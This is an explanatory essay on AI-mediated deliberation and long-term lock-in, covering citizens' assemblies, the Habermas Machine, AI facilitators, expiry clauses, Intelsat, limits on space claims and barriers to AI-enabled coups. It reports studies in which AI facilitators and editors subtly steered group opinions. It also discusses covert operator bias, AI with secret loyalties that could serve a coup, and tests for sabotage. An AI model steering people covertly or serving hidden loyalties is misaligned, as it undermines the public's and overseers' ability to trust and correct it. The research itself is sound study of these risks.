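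In an April 2026 interview, MacAskill left open how widely to distribute power, whether AI systems should have any, and when to make the major decisions, according to a summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. Viatopia is therefore also a stated principle. He compared the task to that of the 1787 US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. The convention also barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then.

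## Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators as small-scale tests

State legislatures chose the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, and none of them represented the people affected by the slave-trade clause. Modern citizens' assemblies choose their members by lot. Nobody has tried a long reflection, but these assemblies use some of the protections it would need. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such bodies worldwide.

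### How an assembly protects its members

Suppose a government wants 100 people to advise it on whether to ban fish farming. If anyone could volunteer, most of the volunteers would be fish farmers and animal campaigners. The organisers therefore invite people at random and choose among those who accept, so that the members resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and social class. According to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), members usually learn about the subject first, then hear from people with a stake in it, and finally discuss proposals and vote.

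A briefing can mislead by leaving things out, so organisers often ask both sides to check it. Members also question experts who disagree with each other, which gives each expert a reason to point out what the others omitted. Trained facilitators lead small groups and stop confident talkers from dominating them. A private vote protects members who would rather not disagree openly with the rest of the group.

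A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, has most of the same parts but doesn't ask the group to agree. Participants answer the same questions privately before and after they deliberate. According to *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), the second set of answers is supposed to show what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. The poll is a small-scale version of idealised deliberation that lasts a weekend instead of an unlimited time.

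Random selection works less well for rare opinions. When 4% of American adults approved of interracial marriage, a random group of 100 had a 98% chance of including at least one person who approved, but a discussion group of ten had only about a one-in-three chance. A lottery also draws only from the people on its list. If Virginia had drawn an assembly from its voters in 1840, every member would have been a white man, and no enslaved person could have questioned the experts.

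### Ireland and America in One Room

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 randomly selected members, with a Supreme Court judge as chair. It spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the restrictions from the constitution.

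The two figures are close, but they measure different things. There was also no comparison group, and the country had been growing more liberal for years, so it is hard to say how much the assembly changed anyone's mind. In March 2024, voters rejected two constitutional amendments that drew on the work of a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the wording. About two-thirds voted against one and about three-quarters against the other.

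The Irish organisers also discovered in 2018 that a recruiter had brought in seven replacement members without following the selection procedure. These members joined after the abortion votes, but a recruiter who wanted a particular result could have done much more damage.

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion about immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A comparison group of more than 800 people who did not attend answered the same questions. Participants became less supportive of many of the proposals that divided the parties most. For example, the share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%.

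A year later, the participants' voting intentions and actual votes still differed from those of the comparison group. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites the follow-up research as evidence that deliberation can durably reduce hostility between supporters of rival parties. These results are more encouraging than those of the one-to-one persuasion trials, in which most of the effect on opinions faded within months, though votes and opinions about one policy are different measures.

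Since the comparison group stayed at home, the experiment can't show which part of the weekend changed participants' minds. They read a briefing, questioned experts and spent four days with strangers from the other party. A slanted briefing might also have had a lasting effect on their views.

### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are expensive, and few people can take part. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could do some of a mediator's work. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

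Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One AI model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner in writing, and rank a new set that takes account of their criticisms. The process takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

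How votes are counted matters because the model may draft almost the same statement twice. If 60 of 100 people favour a compromise, but two versions of it are on the ballot and each person has one vote, the versions might get 30 votes each and lose to a rival with 40. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked system, the Schulze method, in which near-copies don't split the vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Some groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and people preferred the machine's 56% of the time, a fairly narrow margin. The human mediators were amateurs, ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, and they could not revise their statements after criticism.

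The effect on opinions is more relevant to long-run deliberation. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scored 80 − 20 = 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

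People's views may converge because they learned from each other or because the minority gave in. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. But the statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and in an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

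The researchers also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and had no briefing or expert testimony. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups shifted towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured. This is some evidence against steering, but all 200 people used the machine, so nobody knows how their views would have changed without it.

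The AI mediator looks for statements that people will endorse, and it can't check facts. If the planter's son had used it with four other planters in 1840, it might have given his objections disproportionate weight and produced a statement condemning cruelty to enslaved people, which all five could have signed without questioning slavery.

### AI mediators since 2024

No independent team seems to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments, but other researchers have tested AI in live discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 675 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide money among charities. Each group had an AI facilitator in two of its three five-minute discussions. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5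 percentage points less with it than without it, depending on its instructions.

Nobody had told the AI to disfavour that charity. When it summarised a discussion, it often repeated an unusual proposal, which seems to have made it look more like a serious starting point. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. With nine charities, one might shift by chance, though a shift this large would be unlikely. Participants preferred having the facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but they did not share speaking turns more equally. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI steered them.

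Other systems have had smaller effects. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two studies with 894 people in total, in which opinions moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale towards the motion under debate. The facilitator was told to stay neutral, and the discussion itself may have caused the change. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who prepared with an AI changed their opinions about as much as two comparison groups did, but the most extreme opinions within their groups converged more. These participants may have understood each other better, or the AI may have led them all to think about the same things.

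An AI can also help people talk without steering them toward agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages in divisive political conversations. The suggestions improved the conversations but did not change people's policy positions.

Some critics object to seeking common ground. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine that searches for it may interfere with the deliberation he had in mind. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make a wider criticism of treating democracy's troubles as problems for technology to fix. The objection about consensus is stronger for a long reflection than for a town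 budget, because a town has to pass some budget this year, while people thinking for centuries can leave a disagreement open.

A slate of several statements would preserve more disagreement. Revel and Pénigaud describe Generative Social Choice, which aims to give every large enough group with a shared view at least one statement. With 100 people and five statements, a group of 20 is large enough. The slate would need 25 statements for a group of four to be large enough.

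Governments already use simpler tools. Taiwan used Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short comments, to gather opinions on regulating Uber. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, a Stanford team has been testing a platform with the government of Washington, D.C. Micah Weinberg (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate together, but that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this well.

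The Habermas Machine's developers also want to scale it up. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) imagine dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would draft statements of common ground for each table, then for each of ten clusters of tables, and then for all the clusters together. People could check the statements at each level for views that nobody had expressed, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

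This arrangement would give power to whoever assigned the seats. If every level adopted the majority view, 216 people out of 1,000 could decide the outcome, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than a majority vote does, and random seating would make this pattern very unlikely, but someone would have to make sure the seating was random.

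*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading and replying takes people a lot of time. This would make a vast assembly practical. But if a representative changes its position on someone's behalf, that person may find she has agreed to something she has never thought about.

### Attempts to bias the process

Deliberately biasing a facilitator is an obvious way to test these protections, but very few researchers have done it. Spada and Vreeland (2013) describe their study, *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, as the first to assign moderators' preferences at random. They let 107 political science students choose the written work and exams for their course. The students discussed the options in groups of about five and then held a binding vote, without knowing they were in an experiment.

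With neutral moderators, 83% of students chose three short papers and 17% chose one short paper and a final paper. Support for the less popular option rose by about 20 points when moderators argued for it, and support for the popular one rose by 14 points when they argued for that instead. Arguing for the unpopular exam format also moved about 20% of students away from the other format. These effects are large, given that moderators were only supposed to keep the discussion going. However, there were few groups, and the moderators gave arguments as well as their opinions, so some students may have been persuaded by the arguments.

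Real moderators can be less restrained. Spada and Vreeland report that one of them had watched city budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators interrupted participants, shouted and even threatened them. The researchers also cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' conclusions.

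The moderators in the course experiment stated their preferences openly, so the students could discount them. A hidden bias might be harder to resist, but neither Tessler's team nor Parisi's tested a mediator secretly instructed to favour one side. Researchers have often given chatbots such instructions in one-to-one conversations.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI models to draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still tended to favour one side, for example supporting gun control and opposing atheism. When the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, the slant shifted in the expected direction. Whoever runs an AI mediator could therefore probably bias it without changing anything participants can see.

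Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out how a small slant could spread through a network. In their model, everyone repeatedly combines their original opinion with what other people appear to think. Suppose all members of an assembly start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards 80. A message from someone at 50 then reads like 53. If people give a weight of 0.2 to their original opinion and 0.8 to the messages,

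next opinion = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (0.9 × current opinion + 0.1 × 80).

After one exchange, everyone is at 52.4. Each later message starts from a higher opinion, and the AI pushes it up again, until the group settles at about 58.6. A test that stopped after one exchange would therefore miss most of the effect. The total shift is nearly three times the slant in the first message. If people gave their original opinion half as much weight, they would end up at about 64.

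An AI may not need a special role, such as mediator, to influence a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents that took part as ordinary members changed the conventions that groups settled on, through many small adjustments.

### Safeguards against steering and overreliance

Revel and Pénigaud think AI summaries of public opinion should help people notice unexpected agreement or persistent conflict, but should not be used to make binding decisions. A public has no single will for a machine to discover, and any summary depends on choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. People may come to mistake the summary for what they collectively think. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want designers to state these choices openly so that others can challenge them.

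This protects a group's formal authority, but Parisi's groups also made their own final allocations, and the AI still influenced them. Enríquez and colleagues propose protections earlier in the process. People would check the AI's output, the AI would offer several options, and participants could decline to use it. The designers would also slow some steps down to give people time to understand an argument and change their minds.

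In *AIMED*, the philosopher Luca Rivelli (2025) proposes separating the people who work with AI from those who decide. Experts choose a guiding principle and use AI to draft possible rules. A different committee then debates the drafts without AI, writes its own reasons for choosing one, and records any dissent. It can also reject every draft. The AI could not argue with the committee directly, but it could still influence which options the committee sees. For example, if none of the drafts on fish farming included a ban, the committee would have to notice the omission itself.

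*Learning to GUIDE the Group* takes a more technical approach, using a facilitator that follows a rulebook written in ordinary language and cites the rules it has applied, so an outsider can check its behaviour. But an auditor would also need to check the results, since a seemingly harmless rule such as "summarise the proposals so far" might have produced the shift in Parisi's experiment.

Checks of that kind would suit the independent agency that MacAskill proposed in a 2025 Forethought essay to rate AI models on how well they help users reason. No such agency seems to exist yet. MacAskill thought that work in this area could begin immediately, but he did not suggest who would run the agency or pay for it. He guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, so in his view good ratings would also give people a reason to trust the better models.

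To test a model, an agency would have to run the same discussion many times with and without it, and compare what people decided. Relying on user satisfaction would not be enough, because the agency would have rated Parisi's facilitators highly. Asking models for their opinions would not be enough either, because the models in Tsirtsis's study tended to express favourable opinions of atheism but edited other people's posts against it.

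### From a weekend to centuries

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper opens with a public deliberation that took 20 years, over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. The existing rules favoured patients who would gain the most years of life, which seemed unfair to some older people. Doctors, patients and others argued over a replacement through many rounds of consultation, and the eventual formula weighed ten factors. This is a mildly hopeful example, because people with a great deal at stake worked through a real conflict of values. But they could see who received kidneys and how long those patients lived, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether it is wrong to copy a mind and delete it.

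Assemblies also depend on people outside them, who usually choose the question and the experts. A parliament or an electorate can then reject the advice, as Irish voters did in 2024. During a long reflection, people would have to choose their own questions for generations, including whether their way of deliberating was any good. If a bias affected everyone, there would be nobody outside the process to overrule them.

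People would also have far more reason to corrupt a deliberation that could steer the values of a whole civilisation than they had to spend years corrupting a weekend assembly in Texas. An assembly that goes well when no one is seriously attacking it provides little evidence about how it would fare against a superintelligent persuader.

Even the evidence that ordinary assemblies deliberate well is partly indirect. According to *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, researchers commonly infer that real deliberation took place when influences known to spoil it were absent. An assembly drawn only from Virginia's voters could have met that standard if none of its organisers thought the people it left out mattered.

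## Keeping options open and avoiding permanent commitments

When a citizens' assembly gives bad advice, voters can reject it, or a later parliament can repeal the resulting law. Deliberation that lasts for centuries needs similar protection. People will sometimes reach wrong conclusions whatever safeguards they use, so some writers want to prevent them from acting on those conclusions in ways their descendants can't undo.

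### When waiting is worth the risk

Option value is the benefit of delaying an irreversible choice because one may learn more before making it. Suppose people have to decide what to do with other galaxies, and only one choice is right. If they choose now, they have a 60% chance of getting it right. If they reflect first, the chance rises to 90%, but each year a war or a coup may derail the reflection and leave them with nothing. If *s* is the chance that the reflection lasts its full length, waiting is better when

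0.9 × *s* > 0.6,

so *s* has to be more than two-thirds. Over 100 years, that allows a yearly risk of about 0.4%. Over 10,000 years, it allows only about 1 in 25,000. Even if reflection guaranteed the right answer, the acceptable yearly risk over 10,000 years would rise only to about 1 in 20,000.

This is too strict if a derailed reflection can still turn out well. If people had a 30% chance of a good result after a derailment, the reflection would need only a 50% chance of lasting. The calculation should also leave out dangers that choosing now would not remove, such as a pandemic that could kill everyone, because they are not a reason to hurry.

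People may also learn most of what they need early on. Suppose the chance of success, before accounting for risk, starts at 60%, and each 50 years of reflection closes half of the remaining gap to 90%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the best time to stop is after about 115 years, when the overall chance of success peaks at about 75%. After that, the added risk of each further year outweighs the benefit of learning more.

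### How a choice could become permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks advanced technology could let someone fix a society's values for a long time by removing the limits that stopped past rulers, such as death, children who disagreed with them, and institutions that drifted from their founders' aims. Societies have always changed, which gives some reason to doubt this, but he answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles.

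MacAskill's clearest example of a permanent commitment is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. Suppose a country that dominates the world wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes every police and military robot obey that AGI. It stores copies in many places so that nobody can destroy them all. As the working system learns and changes, the country can reload an original copy to check that the current one still interprets the constitution faithfully. He compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

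Values could also become permanent without such a system. Rulers who didn't age could stay in power indefinitely. Parents or governments might be able to choose children's values, as developers already try to do with AI. If the Virginia planter had been able to choose his son's values, the son could have read the same books without being troubled by them. Adults might alter themselves too. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and MacAskill expects that other people might come under social pressure to make themselves unable to hold some disgraceful opinion.

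Fewer things would disrupt a ruler's plans. Once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. Better forecasting would prevent many of the mistakes that have brought governments down. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, even a divided world could keep the same borders indefinitely.

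A government could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. Suppose a world government has a 90% chance of keeping power for ten years, and uses that time to arrange a 90% chance of keeping it for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten such periods, or more than 10,000 years. If it also halved its chance of failure each time, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

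MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through routes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a judgement that relies on AGI arriving within decades. An AI-enforced constitution would face cases its drafters never imagined, so even a faithful system would sometimes make new choices, and people outside the system might have no way to influence them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that a power that dominated Earth would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last for ever.

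### Laws that expire unless people renew them

In a companion essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists ways to keep options open, though he warns that he has not examined them deeply and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. One proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people vote to renew them. Legislators and treaty negotiators would write in the expiry clause, which could set a fixed date, perhaps 20 years away. Expiry could also come after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, which would make sense if AI caused a century's worth of change in two or three years. Thomas Jefferson believed that the earth belongs to the living, and so thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years.

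The obvious weakness of expiry clauses, often called sunset clauses, is that legislators may renew laws routinely. American states and Congress adopted many such clauses from the 1970s onwards, but according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, most of the resulting laws were "simply rubber-stamped for extension". The law review article *Lasting Legislation* describes a similar pattern in federal taxes. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen fairly minor tax provisions were due to expire. A decade later, more than 100 were, including some of the largest tax cuts in American history, and Congress renewed several important ones at the end of 2010. Legislators had used expiry dates partly because budget rules made temporary tax cuts look cheaper.

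Emergency powers are closer to what MacAskill has in mind, because governments adopt them quickly and under pressure. WFD (2022), a British foundation that supports democracy abroad, found that expiry clauses often fail to stop emergency measures from continuing, although many governments put them in their Covid-19 laws and people often regard them as important safeguards.

Texas has had more success by attaching a formal review to each expiry date. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 public bodies due for review over 12 years, or about 22 every two years. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that since 1977 the state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their functions. If Texas had always held reviews at its present rate, it would have held about 530 by 2025, and about 8%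 would have ended in outright abolition. This rough estimate suggests that public bodies can expire under such a system, even if most do not.

A high renewal rate doesn't prove that an expiry clause is useless, since a good law should survive review. The threat of expiry may also change a law or an agency before the renewal vote. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, describe expiry clauses as an important way for state legislatures to assert themselves against governors. Gersen, a legal scholar who studied the laws that followed the September 11 attacks, concludes that temporary legislation has political dangers but should be the normal choice in certain areas of policy.

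Expiry clauses are harder to rely on if AI enforces the law. When Texas abolishes an agency, its staff leave and its budget ends. A law enforced by police robots expires only if the robots stop enforcing it, so the clause depends on corrigible AI. It also depends on voters who are able to disapprove, because a government that could design its citizens to approve of it could win a fair vote every 20 years.

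### What Intelsat shows

MacAskill's example of a temporary commitment that worked is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. The American share could not fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed the United States a veto, although important decisions also needed some support from other members. In return, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. Those talks began in 1969, and the final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took the management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

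The dominant country therefore kept a promise to give up much of its control, which is encouraging. The temporary terms also helped the members agree quickly, because both sides had a reason to put off the hardest questions. The United States wanted an early victory in the space race, while the Europeans expected the American technological lead to shrink and thought they would get a better deal by waiting.

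Countries developing AGI might not have the same reasons to give up control. If AGI helps its owner develop better AI, the leading country's advantage could grow, and after nine years it might no longer need its partners. AGI also matters more to the military than satellites did, so giving up control would be a greater sacrifice.

The interim period also had lasting effects. American officials accepted less influence later because they wanted to make the early decisions, particularly which type of satellite to use. The United States got the high-orbit system it preferred, and the final agreements had to respect the principles of the interim ones. In an AGI project, the early decisions would include what values to give the AI and whose orders it should follow, so the founders could settle the most important questions before the treaty expired.

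Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as its main model. It includes draft treaty text and aims to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. MacAskill considers the governance of such a project, the rights of AI systems and the use of space good candidates for temporary terms, because nobody yet knows enough to settle these questions well.

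### Delaying claims on space

Claims on space could become permanent by default. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first group to arrive may be able to keep them. MacAskill thinks the sun gives off enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and robots to build an industrial base. Even within the solar system, a country that captured most of the sun's energy would have about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and could come to dominate other countries without fighting them.

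Governments could delay this by treaty, or a leading country could set a precedent through its own rules. The United States has the most influence because much of the industry is there. The limits might apply only once AI began to improve itself very quickly, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a trigger makes the limits easier to accept now but might leave little time later. If the space economy started at 0.1% and doubled each year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would reach 1% in a little over three years and overtake Earth's less than seven years after that.

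American policy currently gives companies wide freedom to extract resources in space. MacAskill thinks officials don't discuss large-scale settlement seriously because they consider it extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. He suggests adding a short clause to new space laws that would forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only for science. Few people would have a reason to oppose such a clause today, but the same lack of interest would leave it with few defenders when a company first wanted to break it.

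There has been modest progress since then. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) mentions a six-month research fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars. It proposes a permanent institute, careful inspection of everything launched beyond Earth's orbit, and a ban on interstellar travel until people can devise and enforce good government across space, or until a fixed date such as 2100. Forethought is less confident about this work than about its other ideas, because space may become important only late in the transition to superintelligence. None of the paper's eight projects concerns expiry clauses.

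Letting a rule expire doesn't always keep options open. People regain lost choices when a surveillance law expires, but if a ban on claiming galaxies lapses in 2100, a race to claim them may begin, and the choices the ban protected may disappear within a few years.

### Slowing AI development

MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Slowing it could delay many irreversible decisions at once. Christiano proposed decoupling partly because he thought a pause was too uncertain to rely on, but a slowdown would make decoupling easier by giving people more time to set it up.

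The leading AI countries, currently the United States and China, would have to act. They might act when AI began to do most AI research, or earlier by limiting how many chips or power stations each country built in a year. One country or coalition with a large lead could slow down without being overtaken. It could keep humans involved in important decisions and refuse to pool the computing power of separate companies. MacAskill estimates that pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. He also suggests compulsory safety tests for AI used in AI development.

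Each country has a reason to cheat. Suppose each gains 10 a year while both go slowly and 4 a year while both race. A country that secretly speeds up gains 20 a year until the other finds out and both start racing. Over five years, a country gains 50 if neither cheats. If it cheats, it gains 36 if the other finds out after one year, but 68 if the other takes three. MacAskill is fairly hopeful because he thinks that spying would expose a cheat quickly and that leaders don't want an economy that doubles every six months. However, much of the acceleration may come from better software, which is easier to hide than a power station. The example also assumes that both countries are still competing after five years. If a country could win the whole contest by cheating for one year, the threat of a later race would not deter it.

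A leader could make cheating less tempting by promising to share what it gained. MacAskill argues that 80% of a vast amount of wealth is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. China might agree to let the United States go first if it could verify that promise and trust that its own government would survive. But such an agreement could leave one project with nobody strong enough to challenge it, so MacAskill prefers versions that divide power among several companies or democratic countries.

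Some researchers are working on how to enforce a slowdown. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, proposed slowing the most advanced AI by changing how companies use their computing power. A week earlier it had forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027 and proposed that companies make verified disclosures of how they allocate that power.

### Barriers to autocracy

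An autocrat could make all the other measures useless by cancelling elections, ignoring treaties and claiming space for himself. MacAskill draws on Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's research into AI-enabled coups. They identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader instead of an institution, secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group's exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

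AI developers would have to train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They would also have to limit what even their own executives could do with those systems. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and let more than one branch of government oversee it. Most of these protections would have to be in place before anyone attempted a coup. The refusals would then stop individual orders, such as a president asking an AI to plan the arrest of opposing legislators. To make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves, MacAskill wants people to develop communication tools that governments can't easily censor.

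Forethought's 2026 list includes an independent organisation that would test AI models for sabotage and hidden loyalties. It also includes a coalition of AI researchers who would agree in advance to leave or boycott any project that crosses certain lines. These researchers have a lot of influence now because companies can hardly replace them. They will lose much of it once AI can do their work, so if they form a coalition only when a crisis comes, it may be too late.

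A barrier based on obeying the law will fail if an autocrat can change the law first. Measures against foreign autocracies, such as speeding up AI development in democracies, could intensify the race that MacAskill wants to slow. He also presents a slower intelligence explosion as a way to avoid lock-in, but he accepts that many of these actions carry risks.

Expiry clauses and interim agreements are already in use, but mostly for tax, public agencies and satellites. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project sets out a specific design. The proposed limits on space and barriers to autocracy are mainly principles, although developers and governments could start some of the individual measures now.

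### Attempts to measure lock-in

Knowing whether lock-in had begun would help people decide when to use these safeguards. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study this with historical data. They trained language models on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time. They tested AI systems on three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later values, and talking to simulated people who learned from the AI's answers. In the last task, a system scored well if the simulated people moved towards the values of later centuries.

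Extending moral trends in a straight line worked worse than keeping up with them, and worse than a method that also allowed the trend to change. Qiu and Zhang's team called these results exploratory. The text was almost entirely English, and the historical models only weakly reflected how values had changed. Their scoring also counts any later change as progress, so if people had become crueller in some century, an AI would have scored well for speeding up that change.

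A year later, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studied how people and AI might reinforce each other's mistakes. Suppose Alice tells an AI that she thinks a policy is wrong. The AI combines her view with everyone else's and repeats the result to her. She treats it as independent evidence and becomes more confident, although part of it is her own opinion. The AI then learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

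In their mathematical model, a group is certain to settle on a false answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1.

Trust of 1 means treating someone else's view as being as reliable as one's own. If 100 people and an AI trust each other at 0.11, multiplying the number of people by the two trust levels gives 1.21, and the group goes wrong. At 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group eventually finds the truth. Lock-in may be harder than these numbers suggest, because an AI may give each person less weight as the number of users grows. If it gives each person a weight of 0.01, the group of 100 goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

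Qiu, He and their colleagues had 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model, discuss questions such as whether population decline is good for young people. An AI authority summarised their opinions and shared the summary with them. After 200 rounds, the group had converged on a fairly extreme view on every question tested. This happened in repeated runs, but copies of one language model are probably more alike than 100 real people, and the simulated people had no new evidence to consider.

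The researchers also analysed more than 800,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were. The variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They described the evidence as preliminary. The measures reflect which subjects people write about more than their opinions on those subjects. If thousands of people started asking about abortion, measured variety would fall even if they disagreed as much as before.

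Later work has not settled whether AI use narrows people's interests. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot pursued about 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic over time. But in WildChat, the conversation dataset that Qiu and He's team had used, light and moderate users explored more over time, and heavy users showed no significant change.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled another kind of feedback, in which an AI learns its user's values and then pulls her back towards the values she used to hold. If circumstances change at a steady rate, the user's values lag behind by

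(*p* + *u*) / (*u* × *w*) steps.

Here *p* is how strongly the AI pulls on her, *u* is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she adapts on her own. In their standard case, *p* and *u* are both 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, so she lags by 40 steps, compared with 20 if the AI has no influence. If the AI pulls five times as hard, she lags by 120 steps. If it instead updates five times as fast, she lags by 24.

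In simulations of 1,000 users and their AI assistants, strong influence also slowed recovery after a sudden change. Users kept using their assistants because the two still agreed, even though both were out of date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI should update its picture of people's values more quickly. Their model assumes that some set of values fits the circumstances best, but they don't claim that fitting in is morally right. In 1840s Virginia, for example, the planter's son would have fitted in best by continuing to approve of slavery.

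In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) proposed a test of reasoning that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They used the principle behind Christiano's model of message screening, that a good reasoner can't predict the direction in which its own estimate will move. Suppose a language model's estimates move on average from 70% to 75% on some questions and from 30% to 25% on others. Its starting view predicts the change, which suggests that its reasoning has mostly reinforced that view. The researchers found this pattern across many models and types of question, including moral and political ones. Models that showed it more strongly also made less accurate forecasts. The test could in principle help people check whether their own deliberation is responding to evidence, but the experiments covered only AI.

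Training may make AI models less likely to count the same evidence twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models that learned to track where reports came from. In a simulated feedback loop, people repeated an AI's conclusions without adding evidence, and the models had to avoid treating the repetitions as new support. The training reduced various errors by about 65% to 91%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines a related danger, in which AI systems follow each other's earlier choices, though its main experiment didn't include people.

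People might also stay in an arrangement they could see was getting worse. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses game theory to describe how this could happen when leaving is difficult. For instance, a hospital might want to stop relying on an AI system but no longer have enough doctors who can work without it.

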